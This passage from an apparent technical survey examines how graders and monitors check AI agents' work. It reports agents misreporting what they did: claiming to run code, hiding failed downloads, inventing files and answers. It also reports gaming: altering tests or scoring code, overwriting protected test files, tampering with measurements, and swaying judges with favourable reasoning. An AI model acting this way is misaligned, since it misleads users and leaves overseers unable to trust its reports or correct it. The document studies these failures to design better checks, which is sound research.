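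OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company's earlier model o3 also sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken and said it had completed tasks when it hadn't. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had reported this behavior in April 2025 after testing a pre-release version of o3. The model had no tool for running code in those tests, but it claimed to have run code, sometimes on a laptop of its own, and defended these claims when questioned.

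Transluce suggested several causes. Training that rewards only correct final answers gives no credit for admitting that a task was impossible. A model that learned to use tools in training may imitate their use when they are absent. The system also discards the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asks how it got an answer, the model has no record of it and may make one up. This last cause would produce false accounts even if every grader had perfect information. Transluce was testing the model from outside, so it could not determine which causes were at work.

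OpenAI's system card gives a more general explanation: models can learn to trick fallible graders in reinforcement learning because successful attempts earn a high reward, and they may pick up other deceptive habits from pretraining text. It does not link any particular false claim by o3 to a particular reward. OpenAI later rewarded o3's successor for admitting that it couldn't complete a task, and deceptive answers on tasks with a broken browsing tool fell from 61% to 11%. This shows that rewards can reduce the behaviour, but not that they caused it.

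### Missing files and invented downloads

Guo and colleagues tested how often agents hide a failure when their instructions neither ask nor pressure them to lie. They wrote 200 short tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and put an obstacle in each one. Some tools returned error messages, and some files lacked the necessary information or did not exist.

GPT-5 judged the final responses. It did not need the full log to spot most false reports, because the researchers had created the obstacles themselves and could tell it what an honest response would mention. An agent counted as honest if it disclosed the failure or the real source of its answer. These are the rates of deceptive responses across 11 models:

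| Obstacle | Deceptive behaviour | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken file reader | Answers without disclosing the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| File lacks the information | Answers without disclosing this | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| Unreadable file with a similar one beside it | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
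| No download tool | Hides the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
| No download tool | Invents the file | 22.3% | 5.0% (two models) | 42.5% (Kimi K2) |
| File does not exist online | Hides the failed download | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |
| File does not exist online | Invents the file | 45.0% | 0% (GPT-5) | 70.0% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

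Some tasks also asked a question about the missing file's contents. Agents made up answers at an average reported rate of 97.2% when they had no download tool and 90.3% when the file did not exist. These rates seem to leave out runs in which the agent admitted the problem, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% in a condition where it hid only 30% of failed downloads. The figures suggest that an agent that hides a failed download nearly always invents an answer as well, but they don't show how often agents invent answers across all runs.

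GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file too, but it scored zero because it labelled the contents as synthetic, which counted as honest. Guo and colleagues credit OpenAI's training against deception for GPT-5's good results on the download tasks. However, when it had no download tool, GPT-5 hid 72.5% of failed downloads, about the average for all 11 models. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to how often current agents do this.

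The failures were often visible in the agent's own logs. In one run, the agent searched a file for the dose of the drug Xarelto, and the search printed "Dose found: None". The agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. A grader with access to that log would have had enough evidence to reject the answer.

To find out what encourages the behaviour, the researchers changed the instructions for three of the worst-behaved models. These are the rates of concealment before and after each change:

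| Change | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95.0% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Drop the task that follows the download | 90.0% → 70.0% | 90.0% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60.0% |
| Drop hints about the file's contents | 90.0% → 90.0% | 90.0% → 88.8% | 62.5% → 70.0% |
| Forbid guessing and ask for problems to be reported | 63.8% → 25.0% | 83.3% → 50.0% | 77.5% → 30.0% |

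The effect of the answer format makes dishonesty a less convincing explanation for the concealment in the main table. An agent that may reply only with the letter of an option cannot say that the file would not open, so some of the concealment is obedience to the format. OpenAI noticed the same conflict between following the format and reporting a problem in GPT-5.2, which was more willing to guess about missing images when the prompt demanded only an integer.

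The explicit instruction worked best, but between a quarter and a half of the cases remained. Dropping the follow-up task made agents admit more failed downloads, but the rate of invented files stayed at 52.5% for DeepSeek and rose by 5.0 and 6.3 points for the other two.

Guo and colleagues propose two causes. Training may give more reward to answers that look complete than to answers with a verifiable source, and tool errors may reach the agent as minor text messages that it is not penalised for ignoring. A grader that cannot check tool results could produce the first cause. But the researchers tested only finished models, so the benchmark measures the behaviour without showing what causes it.

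### Giving the grader the log

The most direct remedy is to include every tool call and its raw result in the grader's input. Only a grader with both could catch all three false answers about the sales figure. The results have to come from the program that ran the tool, because the grader couldn't check a summary written by the policy.

Even a genuine log can mislead a careless grader. Some agents in the benchmark wrote a fake document, saved it under the requested file name and read it back. The log of such a run shows a successful read, and the returned text matches the agent's answer. The grader has to notice that the agent created the file a few steps earlier. Raw tool results could also contain instructions aimed at the grader, since attackers sometimes plant instructions in web pages to redirect an agent.

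OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests of how well a language model can monitor the records of coding agents for misconduct. The monitor read 21 real transcripts that staff had rated as serious, and in 97.6% of readings it flagged them at the right level of severity or above. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. The researchers also removed categories from the monitor's instructions to simulate unanticipated kinds of misconduct. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, the monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least level 2, but it gave fewer than half of them level 3, and people mainly review transcripts at levels 3 and 4.

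These figures describe a monitor that checks runs afterwards. Grading is harder during training because the policy changes in response to the reward. If the grader catches familiar kinds of false report but misses more of the unfamiliar ones, training pushes the policy towards the unfamiliar ones. The figures also don't include how often the monitor flags honest runs, and in training each false alarm would penalize an accurate report.

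OpenAI's system cards also report that monitors with access to everything an agent wrote do much better than monitors that read only its actions and final outputs. The extra text is the agent's reasoning, not tool results, so this finding gives only limited support to log-aware graders. Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge but kept the tool calls and final responses, and the average error of their forecasts of misalignment rates grew only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Errors grew most for concealed uncertainty, becoming about three times as large. This makes sense because a model's doubts may appear only in its reasoning, while a judge can check a false statement about a search result without seeing the reasoning.

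### Matching each claim to a call

A grader with a long log may still skim it. A stricter procedure takes the answer apart and looks for the evidence behind each piece. For the sales figure, it would work like this:

1. List what the answer asserts, here that the policy opened the company's page and that the page gives 40 units for March.
2. Find a call in the log that could support each assertion. If there is none, the policy invented the action.
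3. Read what the call contained. A browser call with the query "17 × 23" does not support a claim to have searched for sales figures.
4. Compare the assertion with what the tool returned. A program can do this for numbers, names and dates.
5. Go through the log for failed calls that the task depended on, and check that the answer mentions them.

The third step is necessary because calculator hacking leaves a real browser call in the log, so a checker that matched only tool names would accept it. The last step covers omissions. If an agent doesn't mention a failed download and goes straight on to the analysis, it may not have made any false statement about the download, so a checker that starts from the answer would have nothing to look up.

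If the reward from these checks is the share of claims that the log supports, a policy can raise it by adding easy claims, even if more of its answers then contain an error. Suppose an answer makes 10 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. About 40% of answers will contain an error. If a new policy makes 13 claims per answer, each with a 4% chance of being wrong, the share of correct claims rises from 95% to 96%, but the share of answers with an error also rises, to about 41%.

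OpenAI found a milder version of this with GPT-5.5, on conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. Giving zero reward to any answer with an unsupported claim would remove the benefit of padding answers with extra claims, but it would also favour answers that say very little.

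### Letting the grader open web pages

A log shows a grader what a page said. If the grader can also browse the web, it can check whether the page was right. OpenAI uses a language model with web access to look for factual errors in replies to typical ChatGPT prompts. The GPT-5 system card describes the procedure in more detail for two public benchmarks of long factual answers. First, o3 lists the factual claims in a response and groups them into batches of ten. Another instance of o3 then searches the web to check each batch and marks every claim true, false or unsure.

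People independently checked claims that the ChatGPT grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. If both are right whenever they agree, and the grader is right in, say, 60% of the disagreements, its accuracy would be 90%.

The 75% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims were false. If most claims are true, two checkers who each marked a random tenth of them as false would agree 82% of the time. The comparison also covers only claims that the grader extracted, so it doesn't measure how many the grader missed. OpenAI presents the grader as a way to evaluate finished models, whereas a policy trained against the grader would have many chances to find the kinds of claim it misjudges.

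A grader needs the web or a reference answer to judge the result, and the log to judge the policy's account of its work. If the policy guessed that March sales were 40 and claimed to have looked them up, a browsing grader with no log would find the company's page and confirm the figure. It would catch the wrong number in the first row of the table but neither of the invented searches.

Citations link the claims in an answer to sources, which gives developers of research agents something specific to reward. To check a citation fully, a grader must establish that the page exists, that the policy opened it during the run, that it supports the sentence it is attached to, and that the sentence is true. If the grader checks only that the page exists, the policy can earn reward with real links to irrelevant pages. Checking that the page supports the sentence prevents this, but the policy can still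 cite an unreliable page that repeats its claim.

The reward must also count how many claims have support, not just how good the citations are. Suppose an answer makes ten factual claims and cites a page for four of them, and all four pages support their claims. Every citation is good, but the other six claims have no source. Rewarding only citation quality would teach the policy to cite its safest claims and leave the doubtful ones unsourced. Even with a reward that counts supported claims, the policy may learn to present its answers in a form that seems to need no source. OpenAI's name for the calculator measure refers to avoiding citations, which suggests something similar, although the name alone is not evidence of why GPT-5.1 did it.

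Web pages also change. If the grader opens a page after the company has corrected its March figure, it will mark a report that accurately quoted the old figure as false. Saving the text that the policy received avoids this, and the grader doesn't have to open the page.

### Long logs and the cost of reading them

Williams and colleagues note that an agent's run can include hundreds of tool calls. If a run has 300 calls and each result is 2,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the results alone come to 600,000 tokens. If an algorithm compares 16 runs of the same task, the grader would have to read 9.6 million tokens for a single training example. By comparison, a final answer might take 500 tokens per run.

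Matching claims to calls gives the grader less to read, because a program can search the log and pass on only the relevant results. But the search can miss evidence the grader needs. If a search for "March sales" returns the successful read of a file but not the earlier call that created it, the grader can't see where the file came from.

Developers could also check a random sample of runs in full and punish false reports heavily. Suppose that an honest admission of failure earns 0, a false report earns 1 if nobody catches it and loses P if somebody does. If the grader checks a fraction f of runs and catches a share d of the false reports in them, lying earns on average

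$$1 - f d\,(1 + P)$$

With P = 9 and a grader that catches every false report it checks, checking just over 10% of runs is enough to remove the incentive to lie. If the grader catches 69%, as OpenAI's monitor did on borderline transcripts, the developer has to check about 14.5% of runs. The formula assumes that every false report is equally easy to catch. If the grader never catches some kind of false report, d is zero for that kind, and no amount of checking will discourage it. Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful, since an honest run that the grader wrongly flags loses 9 points.

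### When the tool result is wrong

Suppose the company's page gives March sales as 60 because of a typing error, and the correct figure is 40. The policy reports 60 and names the page. A log-aware grader gives full reward because the report matches the page, while a grader with the correct reference answer gives none. Each score is correct for what that grader measures. If only the reference answer counts, training penalises a faithful report and would reward a policy that ignored the page and guessed 40. If only the log counts, training does not reward the policy for questioning an odd figure or consulting a second source.

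Scoring accurate reporting separately from the correctness of the figure avoids the first problem, because a policy that accurately reports a wrong figure loses only the credit for correctness. The second problem is harder to solve, because the grader has to detect that better evidence was available, for instance by finding a different number on another page in the log or by running its own search.

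Tool results can also be deliberately fake. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems is risky, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' results. The simulator can use the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past calls and read-only network services. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare simulated continuations with real ones and pick the real one. When the simulator had all these aids, GPT-5.4 wrongly picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, it did so 11.6% of the time. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this same judge over several rounds, so a different judge might tell the continuations apart more easily.

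A simulated tool result may be realistic but still false. If the simulator makes up a sales figure, a grader can check whether the policy reported it faithfully, but won't find a web page that confirms it. Graders face the same limit with real tools that modify a system. A command can return "saved successfully" without saving anything, and the log would look the same if it had worked. Only a state check, in which a program inspects the system itself, can detect the failure.

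## Graders that cannot observe the state of the environment

Suppose an online shop has an agent refund a customer $40 on order 1047. The agent has succeeded if the shop's database contains a completed $40 refund for that order when the agent finishes. But the grader may receive only the agent's closing message, a list of its clicks, or a screenshot of the last page. If the agent is a robot, the grader may receive a camera view or sensor readings.

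The closing message is the weakest evidence because the agent can write "I have refunded the $40" whatever happened. The list of clicks shows that the agent pressed the refund button, but not whether the server accepted the request. The screenshot may show a confirmation banner even if the payment fails a minute later, and it won't show a second refund that the agent issued by mistake on another page.

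*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from agents that operate phones and computers. One agent had to record a single video and recorded three, but a judge that saw only the final screenshot passed the run. Another agent had to find a park and gave an answer that read well, but a map 18 steps before the end had shown a closer park. Missing evidence can also count against the agent. In one run, the agent put the right items in the queue in the right order, but the screenshot judge failed it because only the app's playback database showed this.

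### Judging web agents from their records

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested 12 language-model judges on agents that use websites. The researchers collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, with tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and using office software. Experts decided whether each run had succeeded by reviewing the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning, and could open the website itself when these were not enough.

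No judge had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of each judge's approvals went to failed runs. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, meaning that it approved 83.1% of the successful runs.

Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge approves 80% of successful runs and 15% of failed ones. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time, 78% of the approvals are correct. If it succeeds 10% of the time, as it might early in training on hard tasks, only 37% are correct, and most of the reward goes to failures.

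To find out which inputs help, Lù and colleagues varied the information about the final page that they gave to a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini. The accessibility tree is a text outline of the page's elements that includes some details a screenshot does not show.

| View of the final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
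| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted the judge when it had both views of the page. The differences are small and come from one weak model, so this may not apply to newer judges. When Sun, Yu and colleagues added accessibility trees to screenshots for a Gemini 3 Flash verifier, its accuracy stayed at 80.0%, but the share of runs it could decide from the evidence rose from 33% to 75%. No view of the page improved precision much, which is the more striking result in the table.

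One reason the judges made mistakes is that they often believed the agent. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and a judge with no screenshot agreed. In another run, the agent put a box of cereal in the cart but didn't buy it, and the judge counted this as a purchase.

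The judges were even worse at noticing unwanted side effects, such as the accidental second refund. When GPT-4o mini flagged a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time, whichever view of the page it had.

### Finding the right screenshot

A long run by a computer use agent can produce hundreds of screenshots, and the decisive one may be in the middle. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge called the Universal Verifier, which is designed to find it. The judge writes a list of criteria for the task, scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and examines the most relevant ones. It also reads the agent's actions and final answer.

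They compared it with two older judges. WebVoyager's judge reads the final answer and up to 30 screenshots, but not the full list of actions. WebJudge reads all the actions and up to five screenshots, but not the final answer. In this table, a false approval is a failed run the judge passed, and a miss is a successful run it rejected. In-house experts labelled the first set of 140 runs, and annotators from an outside firm labelled the second set of 106.

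| Judge and model | False approvals, first set | Misses, first set | False approvals, second set | Misses, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Giving the older judges a newer model reduced their false approvals but increased their misses, so part of the improvement came from greater strictness. The Universal Verifier's design also seems to help, since the verifier had fewer false approvals than either older judge running the same model, and fewer misses on the first set. But its developers refined it on the first set over 32 experiments, so the 8% from the second set is a better guide than the 1% from the first.

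On the second set, the verifier agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. However, the people also judged from the record of the run, so this agreement can't reveal errors about things the record left out. The same applies to *ANCHOR* (2026), where a judge grading the final screen agreed with human annotators on 87 of 100 runs.

Even expert labels are open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had labelled as successes and judged eight to be failures. Some of the disagreement may come from different standards, such as whether an agent may book through a site the user did not name.

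The Universal Verifier gives one score for whether the agent achieved the user's goal and another for how well it acted. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can get full marks for its conduct. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on training computer-using agents, uses the conduct score to select training examples from live websites, where developers normally can't query the database. It accepts runs that score at least 0.8. This is a sensible way to teach good conduct, but some of the accepted runs may not have achieved the user's goal.

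### When the agent's reasoning sways the judge

Many judges also read the reasoning that the agent writes before each action. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much this text affects the verdict by having a language model rewrite the reasoning in 800 web runs to look more favourable, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Any overall shift in the verdicts therefore came from the rewritten reasoning.

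Judges approved many more failed runs after the rewriting, and false claims of progress had a larger effect than a confident tone. In one test, GPT-4o's rate of false approvals rose by 27.3 percentage points. The rate still rose by 17.5 points when the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, so difficulty reading images explains only part of the effect. In most of these cases, the judge had the evidence it needed but gave too much weight to the agent's account.

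Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning, giving it more time, and taking a vote among several judgements all helped, but none solved the problem. Removing the reasoning prevents this kind of influence, but a list of clicks is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was trying to do. Judges without the reasoning missed more real successes, with recall falling by up to 13 points.

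The judges in this study are from 2025 or earlier, and no agent trained against them. The results therefore show a weakness that an agent could learn to exploit during training, but not how quickly it would.

### Scoring robots from video

A robot's success usually leaves no database record, so developers increasingly have a vision-language model watch a video of the attempt and score it. A camera flattens a three-dimensional scene, which hides some failures. From directly above, a cup held just over a plate looks the same as a cup resting on it. The same loss of depth made the simulated hand look successful when it hovered between the camera and an object.

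Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model scored the robot's progress from 1 to 5, and none did well on every kind of task. The researchers also trained two small models, which ranked first and fourth. On real robots, rewards from the larger model worked better for training than rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as human rewards.

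On three simulated tasks, robot policies trained with more accurate reward models tended to perform better (the correlation was 0.83). Accuracy here is based on the average distance between the predicted and true scores. A reward model could do well on this average and still have a blind spot, such as the space behind the gripper, that a policy learns to exploit.

The training data may not do much to remove such blind spots. Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or by cutting the video short. Both methods produce failures that are visible in the video, so neither produces a failed grasp that looks successful from the camera's position. To teach a reward model about such grasps, developers need recordings of real failures, labeled by someone who had a better view.

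A second camera would help when something blocks the first one, but not when the model misjudges what it sees. *MARVL* (2026), another study of robot rewards, lists poor understanding of spatial relations among the main faults of vision-language models, along with distraction by irrelevant visual details and misread instructions. A pressure sensor in the plate would detect the cup more directly than either camera.

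### Sensors that the policy can influence

The robot could also fool a pressure sensor by pressing on the plate with its finger. Measurement tampering occurs when an AI system manipulates several measurements to make it look as if it achieved a good result when it didn't. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing methods of detecting this.

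The simplest dataset consists of short computer programs about a vault that starts with a diamond inside. A "robber" and a "protector" each run some commands. Three measurements are then taken: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector's commands fix the shininess and description readings, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

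The training data include 5,000 trusted programs, simple enough that the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Among the untrusted programs, 40% have three positive readings and a diamond, and 10% have three positive readings and no diamond. A grader that approved untrusted programs whenever all three readings were positive would be wrong in one out of five approvals. Adding more sensors wouldn't help if the policy could influence those too.

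The detection methods start by training a language model to predict the measurements from the program. To predict a false reading, the model may have to represent the tampering that caused it. One method then trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity to separate trusted programs from those where the sensors disagree, since disagreement often means that someone tampered with only some of the sensors. The hope is that the classifier will also recognise tampering that fooled every sensor.

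Four methods beat simple baselines on the vault programs. The paper's text describes a large gap between these methods and a detector trained on the true answers, but its summary table shows a small one. On a dataset of stories about an AI system with a profit target, the classifier based on disagreement did best but was far from perfect. No method did much better than the baselines at the most realistic task, spotting incorrect code that passes its tests. Roger and colleagues mostly attribute this to how hard the task was for the models they used.

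They wrote or generated the tampering themselves, but agents have since tampered in similar ways unprompted. In late 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, cited reports from the evaluator METR that models had modified tests or scoring code to raise their scores.

One defence is to keep the measurements where the agent can't change them, but this can be difficult. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) audited ten benchmarks for agents. One of them, SWE-Lancer, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password and score 100% without solving any tasks.

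### Checking the refund in the database

For the refund, the developer doesn't need to rely on the agent's message or a screenshot. A state check can query the database directly:

1. The developer loads a test copy of the shop and saves the contents of its database.
2. The developer writes down what must be true at the end: one new refund for order 1047, for $40, to the original card, with the status "completed", and no unrelated changes.
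3. The agent uses the shop's website until it stops.
4. A program outside the agent's control waits for pending payments to settle, then queries the database.
5. The program compares the result with the saved copy and the written conditions. It returns 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

This check catches a false claim of success and a misleading banner because it relies on neither. But its value depends on the conditions in the second step. The table below shows the verdicts of three versions, each adding a condition to the previous one.

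| What the agent did | A refund exists for the order | Also: exactly one, for $40 | Also: nothing unrelated changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded $40 once | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Only claimed to have refunded it | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Refunded $400 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Refunded $40 twice | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Refunded $40 and cancelled another customer's order | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The last version can also be too strict. The shop may automatically record the time of the agent's visit, which harmlessly changes the database. It may also let staff reverse the original payment instead of creating a refund, and the check would then reject a valid way to refund the customer. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a check accept every outcome a successful agent could produce, cover parts of the system that should stay the same, and require a change complex enough that an agent is unlikely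 to make it by accident.

### Where state checks fail

Now suppose the shop's rules forbid the refund because the customer asked too late. The agent should look up the rules, refuse and explain why. The correct final database is identical to the initial one, so a state check passes an agent that does nothing.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues found this problem in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. In 38% of its airline tasks, the request is deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. In training, a policy that could not tell possible requests from impossible ones would get more reward by giving up immediately than by performing as well as the GPT-4o agent.

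Developers can easily find such cases by running an empty agent through every task before training. They can then require evidence that the agent refused correctly, for example by having a judge check that its message states the correct rule.

Checks can also accept the wrong kind of evidence. In a benchmark of hacking skills, one check searched the database log for a particular command without testing whether the database had executed it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that this overstated agents' success by about 33 percentage points. The check relied on a log instead of the database's actual state, and the same mistake lets an agent benefit from hiding its error messages.

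A program that grades a file may check its format but not its content. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) asked models to complete a set of tasks and save the answers to a file. One task was to summarise an article, but the article's file was empty. According to the instructions, a program would check only that every task had an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the article was missing, read the scoring code and invented a summary, which passed the check.

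They also compared four pairs of openly available models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in the scoring more often across eight settings, including this one, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. This suggests that the behavior can carry over from training to new tasks, although one of the pairs also differed in another kind of training.

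Other checks fail agents that completed the task. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section broke because websites changed after the benchmark's release. According to Zhu, Jin and colleagues, this lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. A reward based on such a check would penalise correct work until someone noticed the fault.

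### State checks compared with model judges

*AgentRewardBench* compares the benchmarks' official rules with language-model judges. The rules, which match text, page addresses and page contents, had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. They made fewer false approvals than any language-model judge, but they rejected more than four in ten successful runs. In one case, the correct answer was "Acadia National Park", and the rule rejected a full sentence that gave this answer because it accepted only the name. Not all of these rules inspect a system's state, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well state checks perform.

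False rejections can lower agents' scores and distort comparisons between them. On the WebArena benchmark, an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL ranked above one built on GPT-4o under the rules, but the experts ranked the GPT-4o agent higher.

Sun, Yu and colleagues tried to combine the flexibility of a judge with access to the machine. Their verifier, VeriCUA, first looks around the device to learn where the relevant app keeps its data. It then writes a list of requirements and checks them by reading files, databases and screens, without changing anything. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, it abstains. They compared it with a judge that saw only the final screenshot and with a script that a language model wrote for each task. These are the shares of failed runs that each approved:

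| Environment | Screenshot judge | Generated script | VeriCUA | Runs that VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop computer) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

The generated scripts could read the machine's state, yet they approved about as many failed runs as the screenshot judge did. Access to the state is therefore not enough, because a script also has to query the right place, and the model wrote these scripts without first inspecting the software. The table somewhat overstates VeriCUA's performance because it counts every abstention as a rejection.

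The effect of access to stored data is clearer in a separate comparison on AndroidWorld. VeriCUA could decide 45% of runs when it could inspect only the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases. Its recall rose from 57.6% to 87.9%, and it wrongly approved 3 of the 41 failed runs in both cases.

A handwritten check takes expert time for every new task but almost no time or computation for each run. A judge needs little preparation but must process every run. VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run on AndroidWorld, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for a generated script. Writing the checks takes about half of VeriCUA's time, so reusing them would save some time and tokens in reinforcement learning, which repeats the same task many times.

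A state check needs an environment that the developer can inspect and reset, such as the test copy of the shop. On a live shopping site, the developer can usually see only what a customer sees, so a judge of screenshots may be the only practical option.

The comparison on the three environments also treated the official state checks as correct, but those checks make mistakes. On OSWorld, VeriCUA approved 28 runs that the official check had marked as failures. Sun, Yu and colleagues attribute about 18 of these to errors in the official check. Correcting them would reduce VeriCUA's rate of false approvals there from 13.9% to between 5% and 6%. The other two judges were probably also marked wrong for approving runs that had succeeded.

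## Tests that reveal an uninformed grader

A developer can spot the simplest kind of uninformed grader by reading the template that builds its input. If the template has slots for the question and the answer but none for the sales chart, the developer doesn't need an experiment. Experiments help with less obvious cases, such as a grader that receives the chart but doesn't use it, or a reference answer that the policy can guess.

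### Changing the evidence the grader receives

The most direct test keeps the answers fixed and changes the evidence. If the scores barely move, the grader isn't using it.

Suppose a developer has 200 answers to questions about sales charts, 120 right and 80 wrong, and a grader that passes or fails each one. The developer runs the grader three times:

1. With each answer's own chart.
2. With the same chart saved again in another format, which alters the pixels but not the content.
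3. With a different chart, chosen so that the answer is wrong for it.

A perfect grader would give the same verdicts in the second run as in the first, and would change 120 of the 200 verdicts in the third. The other 80 would stay the same because those answers were wrong in the first run and are still wrong in the third.

Real graders are less steady. If 12 verdicts change in the second run, a grader that ignores the charts should also change about 12 in the third, with the number falling between 6 and 18 about 95% of the time. But 12 is an estimate from one run, so a cautious developer would treat anything up to about 21 changes as consistent with ignoring the charts. If 75 verdicts change in the third run, that is 63 more than expected, which means the grader followed the chart for roughly half of the 120 answers where it mattered.

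With 200 answers, the test misses slight use of the evidence. A grader that used the chart for one in twenty correct answers would produce about 6 extra changes, well within the range expected by chance. Repeating the first run would not measure the noise well, because developers often set graders to give identical output for identical input.

Blanking the chart is easier than finding a suitable replacement, but the result is harder to interpret. A grader may fail every answer because it notices that the chart is missing, which doesn't show that it can read one. Irrelevant images can also change verdicts. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), a study of 13 vision-language judges, found that such images made the judges less stable without giving them useful information. As a control, the researchers kept the image and deleted one paragraph of instructions to see how much changing the prompt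 alone could affect the verdicts.

Khanbayov and Kurban subtract noise as in the example. Their score is the share of verdicts that change when an edit to the image reverses the truth, minus the share that change when the image is only re-encoded. A judge could also react to marks left by the editing tool, so they repeated the test with a control image that had similar marks but the same content. The scores of the eight older judges changed by only 0.025 on average.

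A second measurement separates judges that ignore the image from judges that can't make out the edit. The judge sees the original image and scores two similarly worded answers, one of which contains a false visual detail. A blind judge would score the true answer higher at most half the time, so a better rate shows that the judge uses the image. On one dataset, which had only 22 examples, Llama-3.2-Vision scored the true answer higher every time, yet it scored 0.00 on the editing test. A developer who ran only the editing test would have rejected it as blind.

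Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 0.87 on this second measurement and 0.70 on the editing test. Khanbayov and Kurban attribute 0.14 of the difference to edits the judge missed and the rest to unstable verdicts. A judge can score high on the editing test without being accurate, because one that always gave the wrong verdict would still follow every edit.

When the evidence is text, a language model may not need it. If a developer removes the reference answer to a well-known question, the model may still grade correctly from memory. Swapping in a wrong reference is more informative. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging Against the Reference* with 13 judges told to grade by the reference provided. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%, and most of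 the judges' loss in accuracy came from rejecting answers that matched the new reference.

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, so this weakness seems to be shrinking. Overruling a false reference may be sensible, but a judge that overrules references newer than its knowledge harms training by rejecting correct answers.

Swapping works only for evidence that the grader receives. If the shop's refund database was never part of the input, there is nothing to swap. The result also applies only to the kind of answers in the sample. A grader that checks short answers against the chart may not check the longer, more persuasive ones that training later produces, so the test is worth repeating on outputs from the trained policy.

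### Changing the image the policy receives

If a grader never rewarded looking at images, the policy may have stopped relying on them. A developer can check by swapping or blanking the images in the policy's input. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) reports a study of this kind on medical images. Cohere's community site describes the study in *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*.

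They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model. One had no medical training, one had reinforcement learning on medical questions without images, and one had reinforcement learning on medical questions with images. The training reward was for correct answers. Each model answered 400 questions from four medical benchmarks with the real image, with a grey square, and with a random image from the same benchmark. The main measures are:

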